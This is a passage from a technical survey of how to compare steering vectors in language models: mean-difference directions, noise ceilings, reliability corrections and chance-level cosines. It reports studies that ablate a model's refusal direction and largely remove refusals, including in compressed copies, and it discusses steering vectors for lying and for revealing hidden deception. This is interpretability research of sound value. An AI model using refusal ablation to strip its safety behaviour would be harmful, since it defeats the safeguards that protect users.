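The position matters because a behaviour may occupy only a small part of a text. Suppose a lie takes up 10 tokens of a 200-token response and raises the first number by 4 at those tokens. The lie then adds 0.2 to the response's average. If the dishonest responses are also more formal throughout, and this raises the second number by 0.5 at every token, the mean difference is $(0.2, 0.5)$. Its cosine similarity with the direction for lying is 0.37, so the vector points mostly in the direction for formality. Reading a single token within the lie avoids this dilution, but the researcher has to know where the lie is.

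The method also produces only one direction, even when a behaviour requires several. Wang and colleagues found that five directions were too few for refusals unrelated to safety.

### Testing for a common shift

Braun and colleagues tested the assumption of a common shift on their 36 behaviours, using questions with the answer filled in. For each behaviour, they computed the cosine similarity between each of the 250 paired differences and their mean. They then steered the model on 500 new questions and measured how far steering moved the gap between its raw scores for the two answers towards the behaviour.

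Behaviours whose examples agreed more were easier to steer. The average cosine was 0.48 for the six most steerable behaviours and fell steadily to 0.19 for the six least steerable. Across all 36 behaviours, the average cosine had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the average effect of steering and −0.78 with the share of questions that moved the wrong way. That share was about a third overall and ranged from 3% to 50% between behaviours. A vector with no relation to the behaviour would produce a share of 50%. So would a vector that only favoured the letter A, if A was the answer that showed the behaviour in half of the questions.

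Even 0.48 is not high, since it means that only about 23% of a difference's squared length lies along the vector. Differences with nothing in common would still have a cosine above zero with their mean, because each contributes to it. For example, if 250 differences were mutually perpendicular and equal in length, each would have a cosine of $1/\sqrt{250}$, or about 0.06, with their mean.

Differences that point in different directions partly cancel, which makes the mean-difference vector shorter. If all the differences have the same length, their average cosine with the mean equals the length of the mean divided by their length. In the toy example this is $3/4.24$, or 0.71. Braun's thesis reports that individual differences were about twice as long as the vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable, which fits the cosines. Relative to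 their average, the lengths of the differences varied about as much for behaviours that were easy to steer as for those that were hard to steer, so he attributes unreliable steering mainly to disagreement in direction rather than length.

Braun and colleagues also measured how well the two sets separate along the vector. They projected every activation onto it and computed the discriminability index, which is the gap between the two projected means divided by the typical spread within a set:

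$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}.$$

Here $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the projected means of the two sets, and $\sigma_+^2$ and $\sigma_-^2$ are their variances. The projections formed two tight, separate clusters for one of the corrigibility datasets, which was easy to steer, but overlapped heavily for a dataset about average utilitarianism. The index had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the agreement among differences, and the thesis found that the index also significantly predicted steering success.

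Agreement depends on how the texts are paired, even though the vector does not. In the toy example, the original pairs both have a cosine of 0.71 with the mean, while the swapped pairs have cosines of 0.71 and 0.98. Agreement makes sense for two answers to the same question, but not for harmful and harmless requests matched at random. The discriminability index suits those requests better because it needs no pairs.

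These are correlations from one model, at one layer, on multiple-choice questions. Braun suggests that agreement and steerability may both follow from the model having a coherent linear representation of the behaviour. Tan and colleagues found that how well steering works depends mostly on the set of questions, not the model, which gives some reason to expect the same pattern in other models.

High agreement does not prove that the common shift represents the behaviour. When Braun added instructions or worked examples to the prompts, the differences agreed more, but the vectors steered no more reliably. This is probably because, as with Noël's evaluation frames, the same opposing texts came with every question and added nearly the same shift to every difference. Low agreement is therefore a reason to doubt a vector, but high agreement is reassuring only if nothing besides the behaviour differs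 consistently between the opposing prompts.

### Other ways to find a direction

Subtracting means is one of many ways to get a direction from two sets of activations. *Steering Awareness* (2025) lists nine, including the geometric median, which limits the influence of outliers. Four alternatives are especially relevant to comparisons because each is designed to find something different.

| Method | What it looks for | When it matches the mean difference |
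|---|---|---|
| First principal component of the paired differences | The direction along which the differences vary most | When the differences mostly agree and their mean is not subtracted first |
| Logistic regression | The weights that best predict which set an activation came from | When the sets are equal in size and a strong penalty keeps the weights small |
| Linear discriminant | The direction with the largest gap between the sets relative to the spread within them | When the spread within the sets is the same in every direction |
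| Vector optimised by gradient descent | A shift that makes the model produce chosen outputs | No general condition |

Principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting the mean from the data, which for paired differences is the mean-difference vector itself. Subtracting the mean $(3, 0)$ from the toy differences $(3, 3)$ and $(3, -3)$ leaves $(0, 3)$ and $(0, -3)$. The first component is then $(0, 1)$, which is perpendicular to the mean difference and describes how the differences vary between pairs. If the researcher skips the subtraction, as in a singular value decomposition, and the differences are mostly alike, the leading direction is close to their mean. Wang and colleagues tried both versions alongside the mean difference on refusals that come from safety training. All three controlled refusal in Qwen2.5-3B, but in Llama-3.1-8B the version that subtracts the mean failed,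 as one would expect. A principal component also has no natural sign, so the researcher has to orient it before the sign of a cosine is meaningful.

Logistic regression often gives nearly the same direction as the mean difference. When training starts from zero weights and the two sets are equal in size, the first step of gradient descent points exactly along the mean difference. Later steps give more weight to the examples hardest to classify, which can pull the direction away from the mean difference. Herbster and colleagues steered with logistic regression vectors and report that these closely matched the mean difference at every layer, for both honesty and compassion.

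The linear discriminant corrects for the spread within the sets. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix within them, which records how much the activations vary in each direction, its direction is

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-),$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the means of the two sets. Suppose the means differ by $(3, 3)$, and within each set the first number has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 9, with no correlation between them. The discriminant is then $(3, 0.33)$, which mostly ignores the noisy second number. It separates the sets better, with a $d'$ of 3.2 against 1.9 for the mean difference, and its cosine with the mean difference is 0.78. *Selective Steering* describes the mean difference as the direction that separates the two sets the most, but this holds only for the distance between the projected means. Once the spread counts as well, the discriminant does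 better. (Whitening the activations makes a similar correction.)

A direction can separate the two sets of activations better and still steer the model less well. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) compares how well the two directions control refusal in two models. The mean difference worked better overall, and its advantage was much larger for ablation than for addition. The paper's explanation is that estimating the covariance takes many more examples. With 4,096 numbers per activation, the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, but contrast sets usually contain only a few hundred texts.

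The geometry may also help explain the gap in ablation. In the toy case, ablating the mean difference makes the two means equal, but ablating the discriminant leaves them 62% as far apart as before, so later layers can still use most of what distinguishes the two sets.

Scarce data also weakens one of Braun's comparisons. For behaviours that were hard to steer, the discriminant separated sets that overlapped along the mean difference. But he fitted it to 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each and measured the separation on the same activations. With so many dimensions and so few points, some direction will perfectly separate the points under almost any labelling, including a random one.

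To make an optimised vector, the researcher chooses an output, such as a refusal, and uses gradient descent to adjust a vector until adding it makes the model produce that output. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* gives the main reason for doing this, which is that a mean difference needs examples of the behaviour. If a model is deceptive, researchers may not know any prompt that reveals the deception. The post reports that vectors optimised on one example can change behaviours such as refusal across many other inputs. But the optimisation can produce any shift that leads to the output, even if the model's activations don't move that way when it shows the behaviour without steering. A low cosine between an optimised vector and a mean difference may therefore reflect only the difference in method.

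### Belrose's argument for the mean difference

In a post for the research group EleutherAI, Nora Belrose (2023) gives a theoretical reason to steer with the mean difference. A researcher does not know which direction the model uses to represent a concept. The labels may also be slightly wrong, for example if the texts marked as true include common misconceptions, or the model may use a related concept instead of the labelled one. Belrose asks which vector is safest to add given this uncertainty.

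She assumes that the model reads the concept linearly, as a score $\beta \cdot x + \alpha$ for an activation $x$, with $\beta$ unknown. The only other requirement is that this score, used as a predictor of the researcher's labels, does better than guessing the same value for every text. Let $\delta$ be the mean difference. Then

$$\beta \cdot \delta > 0.$$

If $\beta \cdot \delta$ were zero or negative, the average score would be no higher on texts with the concept than on texts without it. For the usual measures of prediction error, such a score can't beat a constant guess, which contradicts the assumption. So $\beta \cdot \delta$ must be positive. Adding $\delta$ to an activation changes the score by this amount, so it always raises the score.

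No other direction has this guarantee. Suppose $\delta = (3, 0)$, but someone steers with $(3, 1)$ instead. If the model's reading direction is $\beta = (1, -10)$, adding $\delta$ raises the score by 3, while adding $(3, 1)$ lowers it by 7. A similar counterexample exists for any direction with a component perpendicular to $\delta$. Belrose concludes that the mean difference is the best choice in the worst case.

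The guarantee covers only the sign of the effect, whose size can be arbitrarily small. It also depends on the linear score. If the model's behaviour followed such a score exactly, adding the vector would shift the score on every question by the same amount in the same direction, but this did not happen in Braun and colleagues' tests. This may be partly because the vector pushes the model towards one answer letter, but the model's response to the vector may also not be linear.

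The theorem is much less useful for comparing behaviours than for steering, because it guarantees only that the model's reading direction lies within 90 degrees of the mean difference. Two behaviours could have the same mean difference, $(3, 0)$, and so a cosine of 1, while the model reads one along $(1, 10)$ and the other along $(1, -10)$. Both reading directions satisfy Belrose's condition, but the cosine between them is −0.98.

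## How far sampling noise alone moves a vector

Belrose's theorem assumes the mean difference is known, but a researcher estimates it from a few dozen or a few hundred texts. A second batch would give a slightly different vector. Suppose the true difference is $(3, 0)$, one batch gives $(3, 1)$ and another gives $(3, -1)$. Both estimates are close to the true difference, but the cosine between them is only 0.8.

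The noise ceiling, which some papers call the noise floor, is the expected cosine between two independent estimates of the same direction. A cosine between two behaviours means little without the noise ceiling for reference, as the comparison of anger with surprise in the speech model showed.

### A formula for the ceiling

In an activation with thousands of entries, small errors add up in the vector's length but mostly cancel in the dot product. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, uses this to calculate the ceiling on cosine similarity for a mean-difference vector. The reasoning goes back to Charles Spearman's 1904 work on mental tests.

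Suppose each set has $n$ texts, each activation has $d$ entries, and within a set every entry varies independently with variance $\sigma^2$. Each entry of a set's mean then has an error variance of $\sigma^2/n$, and subtracting one mean from the other doubles it to $2\sigma^2/n$. Let $\delta$ be the length of the true difference. For two vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ from separate batches, the expected values are

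$$\mathbb{E}[v_1 \cdot v_2] = \delta^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert v_1 \rVert^2\big] = \delta^2 + \frac{2d\sigma^2}{n}.$$

The errors don't appear in the dot product because they are independent, so their products average to zero. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the approximate cosine:

$$\cos(v_1, v_2) \approx \frac{1}{1 + 2/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\rho^2}{d}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\delta}{\sigma}.$$

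The class separation $\rho$ is the distance between the two means divided by the spread in one dimension. If the researcher has only one batch and splits it in half, each half has $n/2$ texts per set, and the expected cosine between the halves is $1/(1 + 4/\kappa)$. Varshney simulated eleven combinations of $n$, $d$ and $\rho$, and this half-sample formula was off by at most 0.0015.

With $\rho = 33.5$, $d = 1536$ and 32 texts per set, $\kappa$ is 23.4, and the vectors from two full samples have a cosine of about 0.92. For a subtler contrast in a wider model, with $\rho = 5$, $d = 4096$ and 32 texts per set, $\kappa$ is only 0.195 and the cosine is about 0.09. The combined error in each vector has length $16\sigma$, while the true difference has length $5\sigma$. If vectors for two behaviours had a cosine of 0.09 in this setting, the low value could not be used to tell whether the behaviours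 differ, because identical directions would produce the same value. Raising the ceiling to 0.9 would take about 2,950 texts per set.

### How large the separation is in a real model

Varshney measured $\rho$ for refusal in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using 256 harmful requests and 256 harmless instructions. It ranged from 33 to 61 over six layers. Spread over the model's 1,536 dimensions, that is between 0.84 and 1.56 spreads per dimension. The resulting half-sample ceilings ranged from 0.978 to 0.994, and the formula matched the measured agreement to within 0.0008 at every layer.

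Varshney describes these values as the agreement between two independent runs, but they slightly understate it because they come from halves of 128 texts per set. Two runs with all 256 texts would agree at about 0.989 to 0.997.

Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, although the derivation assumes equal variance in every direction. This hardly affects the average cosine, because the formula depends only on the total variance, so a researcher can set $\sigma^2$ to the mean variance per dimension. However, it does make individual cosines scatter more widely around that average.

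Measuring $\rho$ requires some care, because noise lengthens the estimated vector and makes the two sets look further apart than they are. In a simulation with 2,048 dimensions and 256 texts per set, the uncorrected estimate was 5.00 when the true separation was 3.0, and 4.03 when it was 0.5. Subtracting the expected contribution of the noise mostly fixes this:

$$\hat\rho^2 = \frac{\lVert v \rVert^2}{\sigma^2} - \frac{2d}{n}.$$

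The corrected estimates were 2.99 and 0.44, but at the smaller separation the subtraction gave a negative number in 31% of runs, so the data could not reliably show that there was any separation.

Using a value of $\rho$ from another study is risky, and so is guessing whether a flaw in the data will raise or lower it. Varshney found that some of the harmless instructions asked the model to summarise a passage that the loading code had dropped. Varshney had expected such a mixed set to make $\rho$ too low. Repairing the prompts raised $\rho$ from 52.5 to 56.1 at layer 24 but lowered it from 40.9 to 34.3 at layer 4.

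### Good classification from an unstable direction

Refusal is an easy case, since harmful and harmless requests differ a great deal. Scherbakov and colleagues studied subtler contrasts, using 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts. Vectors made from only eight stories per side classified new stories well, with a median AUROC between 0.81 and 0.93 depending on the model, but two such vectors for the same concept had a median cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories per side, the AUROC was at least 0.985 and the cosine was 0.91 to 0.93.

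A vector can classify well and still point mostly in the wrong direction, as in the example with $\rho = 5$. The cosine between an estimate and the true direction is the square root of the ceiling, here $\sqrt{0.09} = 0.30$. The two sets are therefore still $0.30 \times 5 = 1.5$ spreads apart along the estimated vector, which is enough for an AUROC of about 0.85.

The story study also gives an independent check on the formula. If the formula holds, $\cos/(1 - \cos)$ is proportional to $n$, so we can predict the agreement at every larger size from the agreement at eight stories.

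| Stories per side | Predicted from eight stories | Reported | How the stories were drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | | 0.39–0.47 | Each side separately |
| 128 | 0.91–0.93 | 0.91–0.93 | Each side separately |
| 250 | 0.95–0.97 | 0.988–0.990 | In matched pairs |
| 500 | about 0.98 | 0.994–0.995 | In matched pairs |

The prediction is right at 128 and too low at 250 and 500, where the vectors behave as if they had about a quarter of the expected noise. The last column probably explains why. For the smaller samples, Scherbakov and colleagues drew the stories for each side separately, so one side might get more Russian fables or German diaries than the other. For the larger samples, they kept each story with its partner, which has the same language, genre and setup, so whatever the partners share cancels exactly in the subtraction. If partners' activations have a correlation of 0.75, a quarter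 of the noise remains.

This explanation is an inference, but the two matched samples fit the formula when taken on their own. Given 0.988 to 0.990 at 250, the formula predicts 0.994 to 0.995 at 500, which matches the reported values. So drawing whole pairs makes the vector more stable from one sample to the next, even though shuffling partners within a fixed set of texts leaves it unchanged.

Some concepts needed many more stories than others before their vectors converged. Truthfulness against lying, loyalty against betrayal, and egoism against altruism were among the slowest 5% in every model, so each behaviour needs its own ceiling. The best predictor of slow convergence was similar vocabulary in the two sets of stories. A high ceiling may therefore partly reflect differences in vocabulary, and more stories from the same writers would not remove those differences.

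Braun ran a similar test on 36 multiple-choice behaviours and concluded that about 150 pairs are enough for a stable vector. He compared vectors from small samples with a reference vector from 500 pairs, and for most behaviours the cosine passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. But the 500 pairs included the small sample, so the two vectors shared some sampling error. By the reasoning in the derivation above, a behaviour that only just reached 0.9 at 100 pairs would show a cosine of about 0.76 between two separate samples of that size, and one that only just reached 0.95 at 150 pairs would show about 0.86.

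### Correcting an observed cosine

Once the noise in both vectors is known, a researcher can estimate what the cosine between them would be without it. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be their reliabilities, meaning the cosine that each would have with a second vector for the same behaviour from an equally large, independent sample. Then

$$\cos_{\text{true}} \approx \frac{\cos_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{r_1 r_2}}.$$

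The denominator is the ceiling for this particular comparison. Splitting the data in half gives the agreement $h$ between half-samples, and the Spearman–Brown formula converts it to the full sample size:

$$r = \frac{2h}{1 + h}.$$

With $h = 1/(1 + 4/\kappa)$, this gives exactly $1/(1 + 2/\kappa)$.

*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) reports that, in one model, the agreement between half-samples was 0.858 for a direction computed from English texts and 0.105 for one computed from Yoruba texts. The reliabilities are then 0.92 and 0.19, and the ceiling for a comparison between the languages is about 0.42. A measured cosine of 0.4 could therefore occur even if the two underlying directions were the same, so it would not show that the model represents the concept differently in Yoruba. The weights of a trained probe were mostly less stable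 than the mean difference, at 0.516 for English, so switching to a classifier would not have helped.

A low similarity is informative when both reliabilities are high. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applies the same correction to correlations, in a study of which questions a model gets wrong when irrelevant text surrounds them. On one benchmark, each model's pattern had a reliability of at least 0.75, but the correlations between models were close to zero. That much noise could not reduce a strong correlation to near zero, so the models were vulnerable on different questions.

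Sometimes only one side of the comparison is noisy. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) compares brain recordings with a vision model's features, which are the same every time. The recordings had a half-sample reliability of 0.578, or 0.732 for the full sample, and the study divides the measured similarity by $\sqrt{0.732}$, or 0.86. Dividing by 0.732 itself would correct too much, because the model's features add no noise. The same correction applies to the cosine between a steering vector and a direction fixed in the model's weights.

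The correction is unstable when the reliabilities are small. In the example with $\rho = 5$, both reliabilities are 0.09, so the correction multiplies the observed cosine by about 11. An observed 0.05 becomes 0.56, and an observed 0.10 becomes 1.12, which is impossible for a cosine. If the activations varied equally in all 4,096 dimensions, chance would move the observed cosine by only about 0.016. If most of the variation lay in about 100 directions, chance would move the observed cosine by nearly 0.1 and the corrected one by about 1, and the only remedy would be to use more texts.

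An estimated reliability can be negative, and replacing negative values with zero introduces a bias. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) show this in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* for a common estimator based on the variance between repeated recordings. When the signal is weak, the replacement raises estimates that are negative by chance but leaves those that are too high unchanged, so the average estimated ceiling is too high.

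The formula also assumes that the errors in the two vectors are independent. They are not independent if both vectors are computed with the same questions or the same subtracted reference texts. The shared errors then raise the observed cosine, and dividing by the ceiling raises it further.

### Measuring the ceiling by splitting the data

The formula needs an estimate of $\rho$ and assumes that every text is an independent draw. Splitting the data avoids both, but only if the data is split by the right unit. For example, Noël's vectors matched almost perfectly between halves of the tasks but not between different frames. The procedure is as follows.

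1. Choose the unit that would be new if someone repeated the study: the speaker, patient, topic or prompt template, and often not the single text.
2. Divide the units at random into two halves, with every text from one unit in the same half. Keep matched pairs together, and split the reference texts as well.
3. Compute a vector from each half at the same layer and token position, and take the cosine between the two.
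4. Repeat this for 100 or more random divisions and average the cosines to get $h$. (Ten speakers allow only 126 different equal divisions.)
5. Convert $h$ to the full sample size with the Spearman–Brown formula.
6. Do the same for the other behaviour, and set the observed cosine beside $\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$.
7. Report the number of units and texts, the width $d$ and both reliabilities along with the cosine.

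If the two behaviours share texts or units, comparing the first behaviour's vector from one half of the data with the second behaviour's vector from the other half prevents any text from contributing to both vectors. Each vector then comes from half the data, so the ceiling for this comparison is $\sqrt{h_1 h_2}$, without the Spearman–Brown step.

*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) described 768 patients to a model and varied the stated cost of a missed diagnosis or a false alarm. The study split the data by patient, because every patient appeared under every cost and splitting by prompt would have put the same patients in both halves. It then compared the direction for costlier missed diagnoses with the direction for costlier false alarms. In Llama-3.1-70B, the cosine between them stayed close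 to its ceiling for the first 30 layers, then fell to about 0.8. The two directions were indistinguishable in the early layers, which suggests that those layers represented the size of the stated cost but not which error it applied to.

The choice of unit can greatly lower the ceiling even when there are many texts. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, the directions for anger did not agree closely across speakers even with 800 clips per emotion, and more clips from the same ten speakers would barely have helped.

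An uncertainty interval for the cosine has to be based on the same independent units. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026), a study of mathematical concepts, resamples whole mathematical structures with replacement and recomputes its statistics each time. Resampling pairs of structures would treat pairs that share a structure as independent and make the intervals too narrow.

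### Comparing a model with its compressed copies

Varshney developed the ceiling to settle whether steering vectors survive compression. Researchers compute these vectors on the full-precision model, but companies often run a version with each weight rounded to 8 or 4 bits. Chhabra and Khalili had reported in 2025 that the refusal direction survives this rounding in Llama-2-7B, with a cosine of 0.996 between the two versions. Varshney argues that this cosine cannot be interpreted as evidence of preservation, because they did not state how many prompts they used.

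That goes a little too far. A cosine of 0.996 is an angle of about 5 degrees, and independent noise can only have made the angle look larger. Errors from shared prompts could have made it look smaller, but with a separation like Varshney's they would make up only about 2% of each vector's squared length even at 100 prompts per set. Without the sample size, nobody can tell whether the 5 degrees are noise or a small real rotation.

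Varshney's own test used 89 prompts per set on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and simulated the rounding. The refusal direction's cosine with the original was 0.9999 in the 8-bit copy and 0.9647 in the 4-bit copy. Each cosine needs a ceiling measured in the same compressed copy, because rounding errors vary from prompt to prompt and could make the vector noisier without rotating it. The half-sample ceilings were 0.9827 for the 8-bit copy, 0.9803 for the 4-bit copy and 0.9825 for the original, so compression added hardly any noise.

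The 4-bit cosine is 0.0156 below its ceiling, three times the ceiling's spread of 0.0052 over 200 random splits. Varshney had required a gap of twice the spread, and concludes that the direction really rotated, by about 15 degrees. The test is conservative because both models received the same prompts, so the two vectors share much of their sampling error. This should have pushed their cosine above the ceiling, as it did for the 8-bit copy. Varshney reports only that he detected no movement for that copy, since the test would miss any drop below the ceiling smaller than about 0.01.

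Ablating the original direction removed a large share of the refusals at every precision, even at 4-bit, where the direction had rotated. Varshney does not report the exact rates because a simple phrase-matching program labelled the refusals and no one had checked its labels against human judgement.

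## What cosine to expect from unrelated behaviours

A cosine is read on a scale from the chance level, which is the cosine to expect between vectors for unrelated behaviours, up to the noise ceiling. The chance level can be negative, or it can be 0.5 or more, depending on what researchers subtracted to get the vectors and how unevenly the model's activations vary, although researchers usually take it to be zero.

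### Random directions

The usual baseline is the cosine between two random directions. If both are equally likely to point anywhere in $d$ dimensions, their cosine has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), a study of search models, derives this along with the full distribution. We can rotate the space so that the first vector lies along the first axis. If the second vector has length 1, the cosine is then its first entry. The squares of its $d$ entries add up to 1 and no axis is special, so each square averages $1/d$.

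In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016, and only about one pair in 700 has a cosine beyond ±0.05. A cosine of 0.05 is therefore clearly above chance by this standard, even though only 0.25% of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used random directions, whose cosine they give as 0 ± 0.02, as the baseline for vectors meant to make a model admit in its reasoning that it noticed a hint. In Gemma-3 12B, three of the four vectors for different kinds of hint had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with each other. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from different sets of questions were also moderately aligned, although steering had almost no effect in that model. So a cosine above the random baseline evidently doesn't show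 that the vectors share anything that matters to the behaviour.

Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, studied models that write text and draw images with the same weights. For each concept, they computed one vector from sentences and another from pictures. The two vectors for happy against sad had a cosine of 0.47 in the middle layers of one model, where random directions would stay within about ±0.03. The cosines for size, distance and left against right are better evidence than this comparison with random directions, because the same procedure gave values near zero for them. If the procedure alone produced the 0.47, it should have raised those cosines too.

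Random directions are a poor baseline for unrelated behaviours because steering vectors aren't chosen at random. Researchers compute them by subtracting a reference, often the same one each time, from activations that vary far more in some directions than in others.

### Subtracting the same reference twice

Let $a$ and $b$ be the mean activations for two behaviours and $r$ the mean of the reference set that both comparisons use. The vectors are $a - r$ and $b - r$, so the three means form a triangle and the cosine belongs to the angle at $r$. If $p$ and $q$ are the distances from the reference to the two behaviours and $s$ is the distance between the behaviours, the law of cosines gives

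$$\cos(a - r,\; b - r) = \frac{p^2 + q^2 - s^2}{2pq}.$$

When all three distances are equal, the triangle is equilateral, the angle is 60 degrees and the cosine is exactly 0.5. Take $a = (1, 0, 0)$, $b = (0, 1, 0)$ and $r = (0, 0, 1)$, so that each set has one property and shares it with no other. The vectors are $(1, 0, -1)$ and $(0, 1, -1)$. What they have in common is the −1, the loss of whatever was peculiar to the reference texts. (The typical cosines that Joad and colleagues found between kinds of refusal, 0.4 to 0.6, lie around this value.)

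Distances of 3, 3 and 2 give $(9 + 9 - 4)/18$, or 0.78. The behaviours are then closer to each other than to the reference, but the distances do not reveal why. The behaviours may have something in common, or the reference texts may simply be odd. To see the second possibility, suppose each set's mean departs from that of ordinary text in a direction of its own, perpendicular to the others, by the lengths $\ell_a$, $\ell_b$ and $\ell_r$. The cosine is then

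$$\frac{\ell_r^2}{\sqrt{(\ell_a^2 + \ell_r^2)(\ell_b^2 + \ell_r^2)}}.$$

The expected cosine is 0.5 when the two behaviours and the reference depart equally far, 0.2 when the reference departs half as far as the behaviours, and 0.8 when it departs twice as far. The toy refusal vectors were an example of the last case. Their cosine of 0.8 came entirely from formality, because their reference set was unusually casual.

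A second reference set of a different kind can help separate the two explanations. In the example with distances 3, 3 and 2, suppose the new set departs from ordinary text as far as each behaviour does, in yet another direction. The cosine then falls to 0.5 if the first reference was odd, but stays at about 0.8 if the behaviours share a component.

Sampling noise alone produces the same 0.5. Suppose a researcher draws three piles of text at random from one source, calls two of them behaviours and subtracts the mean of the third from both. The true difference is zero, so each vector consists of the error in its own pile minus the error in the reference pile. The reference error appears in both vectors and makes up half of each one's expected squared length. In general, with $n_b$ texts per behaviour and $n_r$ reference texts, the cosine from noise alone is about

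$$\frac{1/n_r}{1/n_b + 1/n_r} = \frac{n_b}{n_b + n_r}.$$

Three hundred reference texts for every hundred behaviour texts bring it down to 0.25, and the opposite ratio raises it to 0.75.

Real vectors contain both signal and noise. If two behaviours have perpendicular true differences and share a reference sample of the same size as their own, their expected cosine is $1/(\kappa + 2)$, where $\kappa$ is defined as in Varshney's formula for the noise ceiling. For his easy contrast, with $\kappa = 23.4$, this is 0.04, which hardly matters. For the subtle contrast with 32 texts per set, where $\kappa$ was 0.195, it is 0.46. This is higher than the cosine of 0.09 expected there between two estimates of the same direction from separate samples, so sharing the reference sample would make unrelated behaviours look more alike than one behaviour measured twice.

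Splitting the data helps here too. Each behaviour's vector can be computed with a different random part of the reference texts, much as the speech study did with its speakers. The noise then adds nothing to the expected cosine, but each vector becomes somewhat noisier, so its noise ceiling has to be calculated from the smaller samples.

Using separate samples of reference texts doesn't remove the effect of their shared true mean. If both samples consist of casual chat, both vectors still point away from casual chat, and the equilateral triangle still gives a cosine of 0.5, even with a million texts in every set. To remove this effect, the researcher needs a different kind of reference text for each behaviour, such as plain answers to the questions that got flattering answers, and truthful answers to the questions that got lies. Otherwise, the researcher has to measure the effect by putting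 unrelated behaviours through the same procedure.

### Subtracting the average of all the categories

Studies of emotions often subtract the mean over all the emotions on their list, which pushes the chance level below zero. Suppose there are $k$ categories, all equally far apart, and let $v_1, \dots, v_k$ be their means minus the overall mean. These vectors add up to zero, so the dot product of $v_1$ with their sum is zero too. That sum contains $v_1$'s squared length once and its dot product with each of the other $k - 1$ vectors, all equal by symmetry. Hence

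$$\cos(v_i, v_j) = -\frac{1}{k - 1}.$$

In the earlier three-point example, with $(0, 0, 1)$ as the reference, the vectors for the other two points have a cosine of 0.5. With the mean of all three points as the reference, that cosine is −0.5. When the reference is the mean of the whole list, the expected cosine between unrelated emotions is −0.045 for a list of 23 but −0.25 for a list of five, so a cosine of 0 between two of the five would be a sign of similarity.

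Even if the categories are not equally far apart, the pairwise cosines must average $-1/(k-1)$ as long as the vectors have equal length, whatever the model represents. Some pairs can have high cosines only if others have low ones, so the cosines cannot show that all the emotions on the list resemble each other.

Mean-centring subtracts the mean activation over general text from activations, because activations share a large offset from zero. In the model of Zeng and colleagues, two random text activations had a cosine of about 0.75, and a text activation and an image activation had 0.65. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, averaged GPT-2-XL's activations over fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories and looked up the tokens that each average favoured most. The three lists were identical and began with "unthinkable",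 "enormous" and "massive". After they subtracted the mean over general training text, the fantasy average favoured "enchanted" and "mystical", and the sports average favoured "victorious" and "triumph".

A mean-difference vector does not need centring, because both of its means contain the offset and the subtraction cancels it. Zeng and colleagues note that centring leaves their steering vectors unchanged. For the same reason, centring cannot correct the cosine between two mean differences that share a reference. Replacing an unusual reference with general text can correct it, because general text has a small $\ell_r$.

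Centring also makes some results look more informative than they are. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) grouped a small language model's activations into clusters and found an average cosine of 0.362 between the cluster centres, which fell to 0.002 after centring. The 0.362 shows how strongly the offset inflates similarity. The 0.002 is weaker evidence that the centres spread evenly in all directions, because vectors of similar length that add up to roughly zero have an average cosine near zero however they are arranged.

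### Dominant directions

If vectors for unrelated behaviours scatter as unevenly as the activations themselves, with variances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ along the main directions, the spread of their cosines is no longer $1/\sqrt{d}$ but approximately

$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}}{\sum_i \lambda_i}.$$

With 4,096 equal variances, the spread is again 0.016. Raising the variance in one direction from 1 to 400 increases the spread to 0.09, although that direction holds only 9% of the total variance.

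Dominant directions can also greatly increase the cosine between particular vectors. For example, the vectors $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$ have a cosine of 0.8. Suppose that across ordinary text the first number has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 1. A difference of 3 in the first number is then one standard deviation, as is a difference of 1 in the second. Whitening divides each number by its standard deviation, so the vectors become $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, and their cosine drops to 0.

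When the entries are correlated, the same operation uses the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the activations:

$$\cos_\Sigma(v, w) = \frac{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} w}{\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}\,\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma^{-1} w}}.$$

Whitening replaces the dot product with a different inner product, the rule that determines lengths and angles. The argument for it is that otherwise a few high-variance directions determine every cosine, even between unrelated behaviours, and these directions may reflect format or position in the text. But a direction can also vary a lot because the model uses it a lot. If the first number in the example is what makes the model refuse, whitening shrinks the most important component the two vectors share.

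### Is one inner product the right one?

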